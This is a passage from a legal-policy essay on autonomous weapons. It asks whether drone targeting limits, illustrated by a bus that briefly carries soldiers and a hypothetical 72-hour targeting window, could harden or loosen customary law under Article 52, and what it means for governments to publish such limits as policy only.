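| Expert group's text, September 2026 | Not binding; leaves open the form of any future instrument | Useful where it restates agreed law, subject to statements such as Turkey's |
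| Review conference mandate, November 2026 | A decision about further work | None on how to choose targets |

### A bus that carried soldiers

The ICRC's working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to its normal route. The bus is a military objective while the army uses it, but not afterwards. A drone that searches for targets on its own may not detect whether the army is using the bus.

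Suppose a vendor sells drones to 30 states and limits them to attacking objects that are military by nature. The drones would not attack a bus, even one full of soldiers, unless a person selected it as a target. At first, most buyers keep the limit because they don't trust the software. Some then publish legal reviews concluding that the duty to verify targets requires the limit for any weapon that can't detect when a bus has returned to civilian use. They put the rule in their manuals and protest when another state's drone hits a bus. If enough states did the same, including major users of such weapons, the limit could become customary law. States that had objected throughout could be exempt.

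The ICRC presents specific restrictions like this rule as "additional and complementary" to existing law. That is a good reason to negotiate a treaty, but it counts against any claim that custom already contains them. The major military powers have also resisted binding rules in Geneva, and their objections would matter a great deal because the International Law Commission gives particular attention to the states most involved in an activity.

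A permissive default could have the opposite effect. Suppose the vendor lets the drone attack any bus that staff have recorded carrying soldiers within the past 72 hours. Suppose also that staff record 100 such buses, and that each day half of those still in military use return to civilian routes. After three days only 12 or 13 would still be carrying soldiers, but the drone would treat all 100 as targets. Article 52 requires an object to be a military objective in the circumstances at the time, so many of these attacks would probably be unlawful.

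The governments' response to a strike that burned a bus full of civilians would matter more to the law than the 72-hour setting. If they called the strike a mistake and shortened the window, they would confirm the existing protection. They might instead claim that a fast war allowed no more than three days of checking. That claim would gain support each time another state copied the default and kept quiet, and a future manual might cite the 72-hour window as ordinary practice.

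Guyot and Moyes (2026), who work for the campaign group Article 36, fear a development of this sort. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, they argue that the "broadly permissive framework" in international talks "risks validating a slide" towards automated violence. They don't show that any rule of custom has changed. Still, custom seems easier to loosen than to tighten, because governments routinely defend their strikes as lawful but seldom announce that the law obliged them to hold fire. Secrecy would slow the loosening, though. If nobody outside the force knows about the 72-hour window, it reduces civilians' protection in practice without changing the law.

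### Publishing a rule as policy only

A government that wants to follow the strict rule without being legally bound by it could publish a statement like this: "Our autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature. We apply this limit as policy. In our view the law also permits attacks on other military objectives." The last two sentences would make it very hard to cite the government's restraint as evidence of a legal duty. Turkey's statement in September did much the same for a whole text.

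Because of the disclaimer, people who ride buses in a war zone learn that a new minister could let drones target their bus without breaking any promise. Allies also can't safely plan around the limit, and an enemy has less reason to match it. If every government attached the same disclaimer to every limit, decades of restraint would do almost nothing to strengthen the law.

Saying nothing about the limit's status would be worse in some ways, because other governments could mistake a later relaxation for a new reading of Article 52. But the government could reduce the disclaimer's drawbacks by naming who can change the limit and promising notice before relaxing it. It could also narrow the disclaimer by describing the duty to verify each target as law, and only the restriction to objects that are military by nature as policy. A later minister could then lift the restriction, but would still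 have to explain how the drone had verified that the bus was carrying soldiers.
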